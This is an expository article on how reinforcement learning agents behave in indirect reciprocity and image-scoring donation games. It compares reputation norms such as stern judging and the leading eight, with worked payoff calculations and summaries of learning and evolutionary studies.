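# Deep reinforcement learning agents in indirect reciprocity and image-scoring games

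## Games in which third parties score what agents do

In indirect reciprocity, an agent that helps a stranger earns a good reputation, and others who know of it help the agent later. Biologists and economists use the idea to explain why people help others they will probably never meet again. Computer scientists have since put reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, into the games those fields use to study it. Some of these are deep reinforcement learning agents, which use a neural network to choose their actions, but much of the work on reputation uses simpler agents that keep a small table of values.

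An agent gives up some reward now to earn a good reputation, and any benefit comes later through the choices of others. An agent that learns only from its own rewards might discover this and cooperate to protect its reputation. It might also find a way to keep a good score while giving up little, or learn to help no one. The outcome depends on the rule observers use to judge, how the agent learns, and what else the designer adds.

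### One round of the donation game

Most of this research uses the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit b. Suppose b = 5 and c = 1, with agent A as the donor and agent B as the recipient. Before acting, A reads B's label, which is either good or bad. Here the label is good and A donates, so A loses 1 and B gains 5. A third agent watches and gives A a new label, in this case good, according to a fixed rule called the norm. If A is the recipient in its next game, its new partner reads that label before deciding whether to donate.

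Without the labels, A would have no reason to donate, because it would lose 1 by donating and no later partner would know whether it had. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) describes refusal, or defection, as the donor's dominant strategy in a single game, meaning that it is the better choice whatever anyone else does. Each refusal leaves the group worse off, since it saves one agent 1 and denies another 5.

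In some studies both players decide at once whether to donate, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) uses this version. If a donor loses 1 and the partner gains 5, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does.

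Labels can make donating worthwhile for A because they let a donation affect what happens afterwards. If donating raises A's chance of receiving one later donation by more than one in five, A can expect to gain more than the 1 it gave up, leaving aside any penalty for the delay. For this to happen, someone has to record the donation, and later partners have to treat good and bad labels differently.

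Direct reciprocity is the older and simpler route to cooperation, in which the same two agents meet repeatedly and each can reward or punish what the other did to it. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse two learners who each remember only the previous round. One cooperative rule the learners can sustain is Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which means cooperating if both made the same choice last round and defecting otherwise. With b = 5, c = 1 and very little random experimentation, this rule is stable as long as a reward one round later counts for more than a quarter as much as the same reward now.

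Indirect reciprocity works even when the same two agents never meet again. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes it as relying on the collective memory of a group, whereas direct reciprocity relies on an individual's memories of a partner. Indirect reciprocity therefore suits an agent that has many partners and meets each only a few times.

### Image scoring as first proposed

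The model that prompted most of this work comes from Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Each player has an image score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player donates and falls by one when it refuses. Being a recipient leaves the score unchanged. Each player also has a fixed threshold k and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Players therefore range from those that help everyone, with a very low k, to those that help nobody, with a very high k.

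Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 such players with b = 1 and c = 0.1. In each generation they drew 125 donor–recipient pairs at random, so each player took part in 2.5 interactions on average and had almost no chance of meeting the same partner twice. Players then left offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring inherited their parent's threshold. In the run they show, every player had the threshold k = 0 after 166 generations. This is the strictest threshold at which players still help a newcomer with a score of zero.

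The result was less stable once a few offspring could mutate to another threshold. Defectors gave way to discriminating players, unconditional helpers then spread by chance among the discriminators, and the helpers allowed defectors to spread again. This cycle repeated without end. Unconditional helpers can spread by chance because nothing selects against them while everyone around them is cooperating.

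In one variation, players looked only at their own score and ignored the recipient's, and cooperation fell below 0.1%. Players had no reason to raise their score, since nobody rewarded a high one. In another variation, only about ten players on average saw each interaction, and everyone else kept their old opinion of the donor. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Ten witnesses are a smaller share of a larger group, so a future partner is less likely to know what the donor did.

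In this second variation, assessment is private, so each agent has its own opinion of every other agent. Most of the learning studies instead assume public assessment, in which all agents share one opinion of each agent. Smit and Santos justify this assumption by supposing either that gossip (signals about third agents that pass from one agent to another) spreads fast or that a central judge broadcasts the result.

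Nowak and Sigmund also gave a reduced version with only two scores, in which a player is good if it donated the last time it was the donor and bad if it refused. Learning studies have mostly used this version. It also makes a weakness of image scoring easy to see, because a player who refuses to help a known defector is labelled bad, just as if it had refused to help a helpful stranger.

### Norms and their codes

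Other norms deal with this by giving the observer more information. Image scoring is a first-order norm, which means the donor's new reputation depends only on what the donor did. A second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's earlier reputation, as *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* sets out.

With two actions and two labels, a second-order norm has to cover four situations. Smit and Santos, like Anastassacos and colleagues, write each norm as four binary digits, one per situation, in this order: defecting against a bad recipient, defecting against a good one, cooperating with a bad one, cooperating with a good one. A 1 means the donor is labelled good, and a 0 means it is labelled bad. Four of the sixteen possible codes appear repeatedly.

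| Norm | Code | Defect against bad | Defect against good | Cooperate with bad | Cooperate with good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0011 | bad | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | 1001 | good | bad | bad | good |
| Simple standing | 1011 | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | 0001 | bad | bad | bad | good |

The second digit is always 0 and the fourth always 1, so all four norms judge it good to help a good recipient and bad to refuse one. They disagree only about bad recipients. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) calls simple standing the most generous of the group, because any action towards a bad recipient is good, and shunning the most intolerant, because any such action is bad. To stay good when facing a bad recipient, a donor has to refuse help under stern judging and give it under image scoring.

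This disagreement matters only if some agents have bad labels. If everyone started good, helped good partners and never made a mistake, no bad labels would appear and the four norms would produce identical behaviour. Researchers therefore include mistakes in their models. In Smit and Santos's model, an agent that intends to donate sometimes fails to do so, and an observer sometimes records the wrong label.

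Third-order norms cover eight situations, so 256 such norms are possible. The best known belong to the "leading eight", a set of pairs that Ohtsuki and Iwasa found can keep cooperation stable. As *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) explains, each pair combines a norm with a separate action rule. The norm determines what label an agent gets, and the action rule determines whether it donates.

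Action rules have four-digit codes too, but the digits stand for different situations. In Anastassacos and colleagues' notation, the digits give an agent's action when both labels are bad, when only its partner's is good, when only its own is good, and when both are good, with 1 for cooperate and 0 for defect. The code 0101 is the discriminator, which cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones whatever its own label. Unconditional defection is 0000 and unconditional cooperation is 1111. The code 0011, which is image scoring when used as a norm, is as an action rule an agent that cooperates only when its own label is good, whatever its partner's label.

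Barring mistakes, a discriminator keeps its good label under stern judging because its actions always count as good under that norm, but under image scoring it loses the label each time it refuses to help a bad partner. Whether an agent gains more from good behaviour than it gives up is a separate calculation, and the answer depends on the norm.

### How the agents learn

In these games, a reinforcement learning agent observes a state, usually a label or a pair of labels, then cooperates or defects and receives the game's payoff as its reward. In Anastassacos and colleagues' first experiments, the state is only the partner's label. Geng and colleagues also include the agent's own label, which gives four states.

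The agent tries to earn as much as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a donation costs 1 and brings a benefit of 5 ten rounds later. At γ = 0.99, that benefit is worth about 4.5 when the agent donates, well above the cost. At γ = 0.5, it is worth about 0.005, and an agent that learned this correctly would not donate.

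Q-learning is the method in most of the small-table studies. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which is its current estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action there. After each interaction it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate β sets how much each experience changes the estimate. The expression in brackets is the difference between the agent's earlier estimate and the value it now has reason to expect.

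An invented example shows how a reputation can acquire value in such a table. An agent with a bad label meets a partner with a good one and cooperates. The partner, a discriminator, refuses to cooperate in return, so the agent's reward is −1. The agent's old estimate for cooperating in this state was 10. Cooperating earns it a good label, and the best estimate in its next state is 12. With γ = 0.99, the new target is −1 + 0.99 × 12, or 10.88. At a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate rises from 10 to 10.0088. It rises despite the immediate loss because the good label puts the agent in a more valuable state. A training run consists of many thousands of such steps.

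Smit and Santos handle the delay differently. In their one-sided game, a donor can only lose payoff and a recipient can only gain it, so an agent that learned only from donating would see only losses. Each recipient therefore credits what it receives, or fails to receive, to its own most recent act as a donor. This links the donation to a later benefit without a chain of estimates from state to state. The link is rough, because the new partner may not be responding to that act.

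An agent also has to try actions that look inferior to find out whether its estimates are wrong. Usually, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Anastassacos and colleagues hold ε at 0.1 throughout, so an agent that has settled on defection still cooperates about 5% of the time, because half of its random actions are donations.

Tables are impractical when an agent faces too many possible observations, as in games where agents move about and see a changing scene. A neural network can instead take the observation as input and output an action or the probability of each action. Policy-gradient methods train this network directly. In the simplest form, the agent plays, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action, and adjusts the network's parameters to make actions with high totals more likely. Actor–critic methods add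 an estimate (the critic) of how good each state is and use it to guide changes to the policy (the actor).

Reputations create a difficulty for these methods that the table example doesn't show. A donation changes the donor's label, which changes how several later partners act. The reward comes only after that, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Reciprocity Gradient* that methods that estimate the value of actions from sampled rewards tend to lose the signal linking the donation to its reward.

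In most of the studies, the agents are independent learners, meaning that each learns from its own rewards and treats the others as part of its environment. Because the others are also learning, this environment keeps changing, and an action that earned rewards earlier may no longer earn them.

### Learning compared with imitation

Nowak and Sigmund's players did not learn during their lives. Each followed a fixed threshold, and successful thresholds became more common in the next generation. Most later theory works the same way, with strategies spreading through either reproduction or imitation of successful agents. Researchers compare reinforcement learners with the predictions of these evolutionary models.

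Geng and colleagues show that the equation for actor–critic learning has nearly the same form as the one biologists use for the spread of strategies. The biologists' equation describes changes in the share of a population that follows a strategy, while the learning equation describes changes in the probability that a single agent takes an action in a given state.

In an evolutionary model, an agent that copies a successful discriminator acquires the whole rule at once, including what to do in situations it has never met. A Q-learner builds the rule one state at a time from its own experience, so it has to meet enough bad partners to learn how to treat them. As Anastassacos and colleagues point out, evolutionary models also start with a ready-made list of strategies. That list normally includes the discriminator, which a learner has to find for itself. The learner also begins among other beginners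 whose behaviour is close to random, so labels carry little information about anyone and a donation seldom brings a return.

A proof that cooperation withstands invasion by rare mutants does not show that learners will reach cooperation. Universal defection remains an equilibrium even under stern judging, because no agent has a reason to earn a good label when all agents ignore the labels. Independent Q-learners often end up in this equilibrium.

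### Cooperation for the sake of reputation

An agent cooperates for reputational reasons when it helps because helping improves its label and a better label brings it more reward later. Researchers can test for this by hiding the agent's acts from everyone, so that helping cannot improve its label, or by making the labels uninformative, so that a better label brings no extra reward. Cooperation that rests on reputation should fall in both experiments.

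In *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009), Engelmann and Fischbacher had groups of 16 students play 80 rounds of a game in which helping cost the donor 6 points and gave the recipient 15. At any time, half of the students had a public score that donors could see, and the other half had a private one. When the recipient's score was public, donors helped 74% of the time if their own score was also public and 37% if it was private. Donors therefore helped about half as often when they could not build a reputation. The help they still gave cannot have been meant to build one, and part of it was selective, since donors with private scores helped more when the recipient had a better record.

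People bring motives such as altruism and a sense of fairness to the laboratory. An agent trained only on the payoffs of the donation game has no such motives, so its cooperation should drop to the few per cent that random exploration produces when its acts are hidden. A fair test compares agents trained with an observer to agents trained without one. A trained agent can respond to being unobserved only if its state includes that fact. Otherwise, if the designer removes the observer after training and keeps the policy fixed, the agent will continue to donate.

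Anastassacos and colleagues provide a control for the second experiment, a norm coded 0000 that gives everyone a bad label whatever they do. If cooperation is as common under this norm as under stern judging, reputation is not causing it. The control is worth running because learners can appear to cooperate without an incentive. Geng and colleagues found that two Q-learners playing one-shot donation games, with no labels and no memory, can settle into cooperating most of the time if their initial estimates are optimistic and they explore too little. With b = 5 and c = 1, this can happen at any exploration rate below about 0.55. Defection still has the higher payoff throughout, but the learners do not discover this because they rarely update their estimate of the action they are not taking.

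Unconditional cooperation is harder to spot. In a population where nearly everyone is good, an agent that helps everybody acts almost exactly like a discriminator, so their overall rates of cooperation are nearly the same. To tell them apart, one has to check how the agent treats a partner labelled bad, either by reading its table or by pairing it with such a partner.

Lin and colleagues include a condition that rules out direct reciprocity by having each pair of agents meet exactly once per episode. Agents cannot return a partner's favour, so they can reciprocate only on the basis of reputation.

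Even if agents cooperate less when their identities are hidden, an added reward may explain why they cooperated. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, studied Clean Up, a game in which apples, the game's only source of reward, keep growing only if some players do cleaning that earns them nothing. Human groups cooperated when members could identify one another and failed when they were anonymous, and the learning agents showed the same difference. But McKee and colleagues had given the agents an intrinsic motivation for reputation. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes a reward of this kind, which is added to what agents earn from apples and encourages them to contribute more to the group than others do. Anonymity could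 remove both this bonus and any benefit from other players' good opinion, so the fall in cooperation is not enough to identify which of the two had sustained it. Lin and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by training their agent only on the donation game's payoffs.

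## When a good reputation repays its cost, norm by norm

Suppose nearly everyone in a population is a discriminator with a good label. Each round, an agent meets a new partner and both decide at the same time whether to donate. The partner sees the agent's label with probability q and otherwise treats the agent as good. Geng and colleagues study learners in this setting, which is simple enough that we can calculate the value of a good label by hand.

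If the agent helps a good partner, it pays c and carries a good label into the next round. If it refuses, it saves c and carries a bad one. The choice has no effect on what the agent receives this round, because the partner is responding to the old label. In the next round, though, a new partner will see a bad label with probability q and withhold b. The expected loss is qb, and since it comes one round later, it counts as γqb now. Helping therefore pays when

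γqb > c

The loss lasts only one round because the agent can get its good label back by helping its next good partner.

With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, a label that everyone sees (q = 1) is worth 4.5, so helping yields 3.5 more than refusing. If partners see the label only one time in five (q = 0.2), it is worth 0.9, and helping yields 0.1 less than refusing. Helping and refusing yield the same when partners see the label about 22% of the time. Geng and colleagues' formulas for long-run value give the same difference. At q = 1, an agent that always helps good partners can expect a discounted total of 40, and one that refuses once and then helps again can expect 36.5.

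The condition is a little stricter when only one player donates at a time, as in Smit and Santos's model. An agent might then receive several times, or not at all, before it next donates. If it is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each interaction, a good label is worth γqb/(2 − γ), which is about 4.1 at q = 1. Partners would have to see the label at least about 24% of the time for helping to be worthwhile.

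### Partners with a bad label

The calculation so far holds under all four norms, which differ only in how they judge actions toward bad partners. Helping a bad partner still costs c, and what the agent gets in return depends on how the norm labels helping and refusing.

When the partner has a bad label, image scoring still gives a good label for helping and a bad one for refusing, as it does with a good partner, so the gain from helping is again γqb − c. Stern judging reverses these labels, so an agent that helps loses both c and the value of a good label. The agent's choice doesn't affect its label under simple standing, where it is always good, or under shunning, where it is always bad, so the gain from helping is −c under both norms.

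| Norm | Gain from helping a good partner | Gain from helping a bad partner | The same at q = 1 | The same at q = 0.2 | Best action towards a bad partner at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | γqb − c | γqb − c | 3.5 | −0.1 | help |
| Stern judging | γqb − c | −c − γqb | −5.5 | −1.9 | refuse |
| Simple standing | γqb − c | −c | −1 | −1 | refuse |
| Shunning | γqb − c | −c | −1 | −1 | refuse |

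Under image scoring, discriminating is never the agent's single best policy. The agent does better by helping everyone when γqb > c and by helping no one when γqb < c. The partner's label doesn't affect the agent's own payoff, so a self-interested agent has no reason to use it.

Under the other three norms, discriminating is the best response whenever γqb exceeds c. Shunning has a different problem once agents make mistakes. A discriminator that meets a bad partner refuses to help, as it should, and gets a bad label. Its next partner then refuses to help it and gets a bad label too.

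A short calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose that 2% of intended donations fail, that observers record the wrong label 2% of the time, and that everyone can see the labels. A discriminator that meets a good partner ends up with a good label about 96% of the time. If it meets a bad partner, it ends up with a good label 98% of the time under stern judging or simple standing, but only 2% of the time under shunning. If g is the share of agents with good labels, it settles where

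g = 0.96g + 0.98(1 − g) under stern judging and simple standing

g = 0.96g + 0.02(1 − g) under shunning

About 96% of agents have good labels according to the first equation, and about a third according to the second. Under shunning, reducing both error rates to 0.1% would still leave only a third of agents with good labels, because each mistake sets off a chain of refusals that only another mistake or a lucky run of good partners can interrupt.

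A population of discriminators would have the same distribution of labels under image scoring as under shunning, because the two norms differ only in how they label agents that help bad partners, and discriminators never do that. Under image scoring, but not shunning, an agent can keep a good label by helping a bad partner.

### How punishment unravels under image scoring

If agents respond to this incentive, some will start to help everyone. Those agents no longer punish a bad label, so a good label becomes less valuable. When a share d of partners still discriminates, a good label is worth γqbd. With the same numbers and q = 1, this exceeds c when more than 22% of partners discriminate. Above that level agents gain by helping everyone, which reduces the share of discriminators further, and below it they gain by helping no one. At exactly 22%, discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors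 all earn the same, so nothing keeps defectors out.

Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, examine why image-scoring strategies had done best in simulations even though analytical arguments showed that using them was not in an individual's interest. They point out that the simulations followed a small group with no migration from outside. In such a group, strategies can spread by chance even when they do not benefit the individuals that follow them, and chance played a large part in Nowak and Sigmund's results.

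Nowak and Sigmund's full model used a running score, which makes the penalty for refusing less severe than in the two-label version. A player with a score of 3 can refuse once and still meet a partner's threshold of 0. But the running score still gives the player no reason to discriminate, because the risk of refusing depends on the player's own score, which drops by one point whoever the recipient is.

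Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, conclude that indirect reciprocity cannot be based on image scoring when errors occur. Errors matter because without them discriminators in a cooperative population would never meet a bad partner, and so would never lower their own image scores by refusing one. Panchanathan and Boyd find that cooperation is evolutionarily stable if individuals use a standing strategy instead. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, a donor can then refuse someone in bad standing without losing its own good standing, as under simple standing.

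The objection concerns what individuals gain, but a group might still be better off if its members punished defectors, even at a loss to themselves. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, notes that giving to defectors erodes cooperation. In his model, image scoring with random pairing produces cycles of cooperation and defection, much like those in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations with mutation. Cooperation under image scoring can therefore last for long stretches without being stable.

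Stern judging gives the strongest incentive to punish. In *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), the norm emerges from a model in which selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. Pacheco and colleagues attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, with harsh punishment followed by quick forgiveness. Both features appear in the calculation above, where an agent that helps a bad partner loses 5.5, while an agent with a bad label can regain a good one in one round by helping a good partner.

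### The leading eight

To find the leading eight, Ohtsuki and Iwasa paired all 256 norms of up to third order with each of the 16 action rules. Of these 4,096 pairs, eight were evolutionarily stable and produced high levels of cooperation in the donation game, even when b was only slightly larger than c.

The eight pairs agree on five of the eight situations a norm has to cover:

- An agent that helps a good partner gets a good label, whatever label it had before (two situations).
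- An agent that refuses a good partner gets a bad label, whatever label it had before (two situations).
- A good agent that refuses a bad partner keeps its good label.

Image scoring and shunning both fail on the last point. The action in each of the three remaining situations can be judged good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. The names and numbering below follow *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026). L4 combines simple standing for good agents with stern judging for bad ones, and L5 does the opposite.

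| Pair | Norm | Good agent helps bad partner | Bad agent helps bad partner | Bad agent refuses bad partner | Action rule when both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Standing | good | good | bad | help |
| L2 | Consistent standing | bad | good | bad | help |
| L3 | Simple standing | good | good | good | refuse |
| L4 | Simple standing / stern judging | good | bad | good | refuse |
| L5 | Stern judging / simple standing | bad | good | good | refuse |
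| L6 | Stern judging | bad | bad | good | refuse |
| L7 | Staying | good | bad | bad | refuse |
| L8 | Judging | bad | bad | bad | refuse |

L3 to L8 use the discriminator. L1 and L2 use what Peña and colleagues call the contrite discriminator, coded 1101. A player using this strategy acts as a discriminator while its own label is good, but helps any partner when its label is bad, to make amends.

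The same inequality explains all eight action rules. Take q = 1 and a population in which nearly everyone is good:

- With a good partner, helping secures a good label and refusing brings a bad one, so helping pays when γb > c.
- A good agent that meets a bad partner keeps its good label by refusing. Helping would cost c and could not produce a better label.
- When both agents are bad, helping is worth its cost only if it leads to a good label and refusing leads to a bad one. This is true only of L1 and L2, and in those pairs the agent helps.

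*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* explains that under L7, the Staying norm, observers do not reassess an agent that meets a bad partner, so the agent keeps its current label. None of the four simpler norms treats bad partners this way. A good agent can refuse to help a bad partner without penalty, but a bad agent must wait for a good partner before it can regain a good label.

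### From best responses to stable learning

Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested whether rare mutants could invade a population, whereas Geng and colleagues ask whether a policy is stable when every agent keeps learning from its own rewards. Their theorem reduces this question to a check like the one above. A policy is a stable outcome of Q-learning if, when every agent follows it, the action it prescribes has strictly the highest long-run value in every state, for every agent. Learners whose estimates are slightly off will then move back towards the correct values.

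The proof uses the gap in value between the best action and the next best. Let Δ be the smallest such gap in any state. As long as every estimate is within Δ/2 of its correct value, agents keep choosing the same actions except when they explore at random. Each learner then faces an environment that has stopped changing, and ordinary Q-learning corrects the remaining errors. The argument assumes a small learning rate and some exploration, so that agents keep visiting every state.

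In the table of gains, at q = 1 and with very little exploration, the smallest gap for a discriminator under stern judging is 3.5, so the proof allows errors of up to 1.75 in its estimates. Under simple standing, the smallest gap is 1, the cost saved by refusing a bad partner, so the proof allows errors of only up to 0.5. Learners might also recover from larger errors than the proof covers.

The same check works for actor–critic learning. Near the policy in question, the probability of each other action shrinks at a rate proportional to how much worse that action is. Geng and colleagues' result therefore holds whether an agent stores values or adjusts its policy directly. The theorem assumes that agents have a separate table entry for each state, so it does not cover neural networks, in which an update for one state can change the agent's behaviour in others.

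For image scoring, Geng and colleagues find that the discriminator is stable if and only if γq > c/b, the inequality derived above. However, their analysis lets agents choose an action only when they see their partner as good, and forces them to defect otherwise. The result therefore shows that agents will keep helping good partners if they are certain to refuse bad ones. It does not address Leimar and Hammerstein's objection about why an agent would refuse bad partners in the first place.

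If the agents could also choose how to treat bad partners, the discriminator would not meet Geng and colleagues' criterion. Whenever γq > c/b, helping a bad partner has a higher value than refusing, so the prescribed action is not the best one. By the theorem's converse, a policy cannot be the preferred behaviour in any equilibrium of Q-learning if, in some state, another action is strictly better than the one it prescribes.

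The result for the leading eight has no such restriction. With perfectly visible labels and very little exploration, all eight pairs are stable if and only if γ > c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, a reward one round later must count for more than a fifth as much as the same reward now. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift requires slightly more patience when the same two agents meet repeatedly, with a threshold of a quarter.

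Geng and colleagues also show that the values change continuously as q falls from 1, so the result still holds if partners occasionally miss a label. They do not calculate how many labels partners can miss before it fails. Hidden labels cause another problem under stern judging. An agent that cannot see its partner's label treats the partner as good, so if the partner is bad, the agent gives up payoff to help it and gets a bad label.

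### Whether learners get there

Universal defection is also stable under every norm, so learners that start there need some way to leave that state. Helping raises a learner's payoff only when enough partners discriminate. With γ = 0.9 and q = 1, the required share is 22%, as in the image-scoring calculation. A learner that discriminates while all the others defect would reduce its own payoff.

Geng and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which every agent starts with estimates that favour defection in all states. In the image-scoring version, 100 Q-learners play with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. Over 100 independent runs, the agents move from unconditional defection to discriminating. These agents, too, can only defect against bad partners, so they only learn to help good ones. In further simulations of the leading eight, agents that start from unconditional defection can converge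 to each of the eight action rules.

This goes beyond the theorem by showing that learners can cross from one stable outcome to another. Geng and colleagues attribute the crossing to chance. Their agents update their estimates after each batch of 64 interactions, which gives a noisy measure of what each action is worth. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. A lucky batch can make helping look worthwhile, and helping becomes worthwhile if enough agents help good partners and refuse bad ones.

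The direct test of this explanation uses a different game, the stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice and both do better when both cooperate than when both defect. Geng and colleagues started Q-learners at mutual defection and found that they switched to cooperation faster with smaller batches. They did not report the same comparison for reputations, where it is harder for a lucky batch to cause this switch. In a stag hunt, an agent that cooperates benefits at once if its partner happens to cooperate too, whereas with reputations the benefit comes a round later and from someone else.

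Two other choices in the simulations favour cooperation. Exploration starts at 100% and falls to 1%, so the agents act randomly at first and see many donations and good labels, even though their initial estimates favour defection. The discount factor is 0.999, far above the 0.22 that the inequality requires at q = 0.9. The simulations therefore show that very patient learners with a long period of exploration can move away from defection, but not how often learners would do so near the threshold. Anastassacos and colleagues' Q-learners did not reach cooperation reliably without extra help.

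### Stability beyond the donation game

Peña and colleagues extend the search for stable pairs to norms that also depend on the partner's action. Combining the 65,536 such norms with the 16 action rules gives 1,048,576 pairs, which they call moral systems. Their stability analysis uses no learning agents. They calculate how often members of a population cooperate under each system, then test whether any of the 15 other action rules would earn more as a rare mutant.

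Peña and colleagues run the test on prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts. R is the payoff when both players cooperate, and P is the payoff when both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 is a prisoner's dilemma with R = 4, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 0. In a snowdrift game, a player does better by cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator. For each kind of game, they measure the share of possible payoffs at which a system is stable, then average the three shares.

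With both error rates at 2%, 1,024 systems form a clearly separate cluster with high cooperation and high average stability. In all of them, good agents help good partners and refuse bad ones, and the norm is consistent, meaning agents get a good label exactly when they follow the system's own action rule. Consistency is required only when the partner also follows the rule. Of the leading eight, only L2 and L6 (stern judging) are in this cluster.

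Simple standing shows the effect of inconsistency. Discriminators refuse bad partners, but under simple standing an agent that helps one also gets a good label. This does no harm in the donation game, because the helper loses c and gets no better label than by refusing. In a stag hunt, however, a bad partner that discriminates will cooperate with a good agent, so the good agent gets R by helping and the smaller payoff T by refusing. Agents that help everyone then earn more than discriminators and can spread. The same happens under L1, L4 and L7, which also give a good label to a good agent that helps a bad partner.

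Stern judging avoids this, but in some snowdrift games it has a weakness when two bad agents meet. For example, take R = 8, S = 6, T = 9 and P = 0. A discriminator defects against its bad partner and gets 0, but it also gets a good label and so receives 8 in the next round. A contrite mutant cooperates and gets 6. Stern judging then labels it bad, so its next partner defects and it gets 6 again. The mutant's total is 12 against the discriminator's 8, so it can invade. In the donation game, the mutant's total is −2 against the discriminator's 4, so it cannot invade.

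L2 resists both kinds of invader. Peña and colleagues prove that when players always carry out their intended actions and labelling errors are extremely rare, every highly cooperative system that is stable in all three kinds of game combines the contrite discriminator with a consistent norm. There are 256 such systems, and L2 is the only member of the leading eight among them.

This ranking does not show that the other members of the leading eight do worse in the donation game. Peña and colleagues find that all eight are stable across every prisoner's dilemma when errors are rare. Half of the 1,024 systems in the cluster do worse in these games. Under their action rules, an agent with a bad label defects against good partners, and other strategies can invade them in donation games where b is less than twice c. Snowdrift games and stag hunts account for two-thirds of the weight in the average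 that places them above most of the leading eight.

The analysis also assumes that assessment is public, whereas observers with private opinions can disagree about whether a refusal was justified. Nor does it establish whether learners could acquire the contrite rule. L2 and L6 differ only in what happens when both agents are bad. If about 4% of labels are bad, as in the earlier calculation for stern judging, two bad agents meet in only about one in 700 interactions. Once exploration has faded, a learner would therefore have little chance to discover whether making amends increases its payoff.

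## Independent Q-learners under an imposed norm

Once enough agents discriminate under stern judging, each does best by continuing to discriminate. Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether Q-learners would reach that point on their own. They trained ten agents, each with its own table of values, and had a central observer label every agent according to stern judging. The agents could not change the norm, so they only had to learn how to act on the labels.

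### Ten learners under stern judging

A run lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each. In every encounter, two agents played the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1, and the observer then gave each of them a new label, making a mistake about once in a thousand labels. The agents updated their Q-tables from stored experiences, and refreshed this memory every episode to avoid learning from behaviour their partners had abandoned. The learning rate was 0.01, the discount factor 0.99 and the exploration rate 0.1. For each value of b, the researchers averaged 20 runs with different random seeds and calculated the level of cooperation from the rewards in the second half of each run.

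At b = 10, the agents reached about 40% cooperation. At b = 5, they cooperated barely more than agents under the control norm that labels everyone bad. Evolutionary models predict much more cooperation for a population of this size at b = 5, which Anastassacos and colleagues put at 75% in one passage and 70% in another.

Each agent played about 400,000 times in a run, assuming each encounter involves one pair. Even in longer experiments of 50,000 episodes, agents without added help mostly ended up defecting unconditionally.

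The 40% at b = 10 is an average over 20 runs. Every agent might have cooperated some of the time in every run, or about eight runs might have reached nearly full cooperation while the other twelve stayed at the 5% that random exploration produces. We would expect the second pattern if the game has two stable outcomes, as Anastassacos and colleagues argue.

### Reputation turns the dilemma into a stag hunt

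Anastassacos and colleagues argue that the agents fail because defection is still an equilibrium under stern judging. In their view, reputation turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, and the agents get stuck in the worse of its two equilibria.

We can check this by comparing two fixed rules, discriminating and always defecting, with b = 5, c = 1 and no mistakes. Among discriminators, an agent that discriminates earns 4 per round, while one that always defects has a permanent bad label and earns nothing. Among defectors, an agent that always defects also earns nothing, while one that discriminates loses 0.5 per round on average, because it helps the half of its partners with good labels and gets nothing back. Those defectors have good labels because stern judging assigns a good label for defecting against a bad partner.

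In a mixed population, the better rule depends on the share d of discriminators. Discriminators always have good labels, and a defector has one if its last partner was bad. The share g of good labels therefore satisfies g = d + (1 − d)(1 − g), which gives g = 1/(2 − d). Compared with a defector, a discriminator pays an extra cg per round for helping good partners. It also receives an extra bdg, because a defector has a bad label with probability g and discriminators then refuse to help it. The advantage of discriminating is

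(bd − c)/(2 − d)

With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators' payoff advantage over defectors is −0.26 when 10% of agents discriminate, zero at 20%, 0.29 at 30% and 1 at 50%. The tipping point is therefore 20%. If fewer agents than that discriminate, their share should fall. Above 20%, their advantage grows as more agents join them. Exploration raises the tipping point slightly in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment, because a discriminator that acts at random 10% of the time treats good and bad partners less differently. Including exploration and the discount factor, the tipping point is about 22% of an agent's partners at b = 5 and about 11% at b = 10. This difference may be why the agents cooperated more at the higher benefit.

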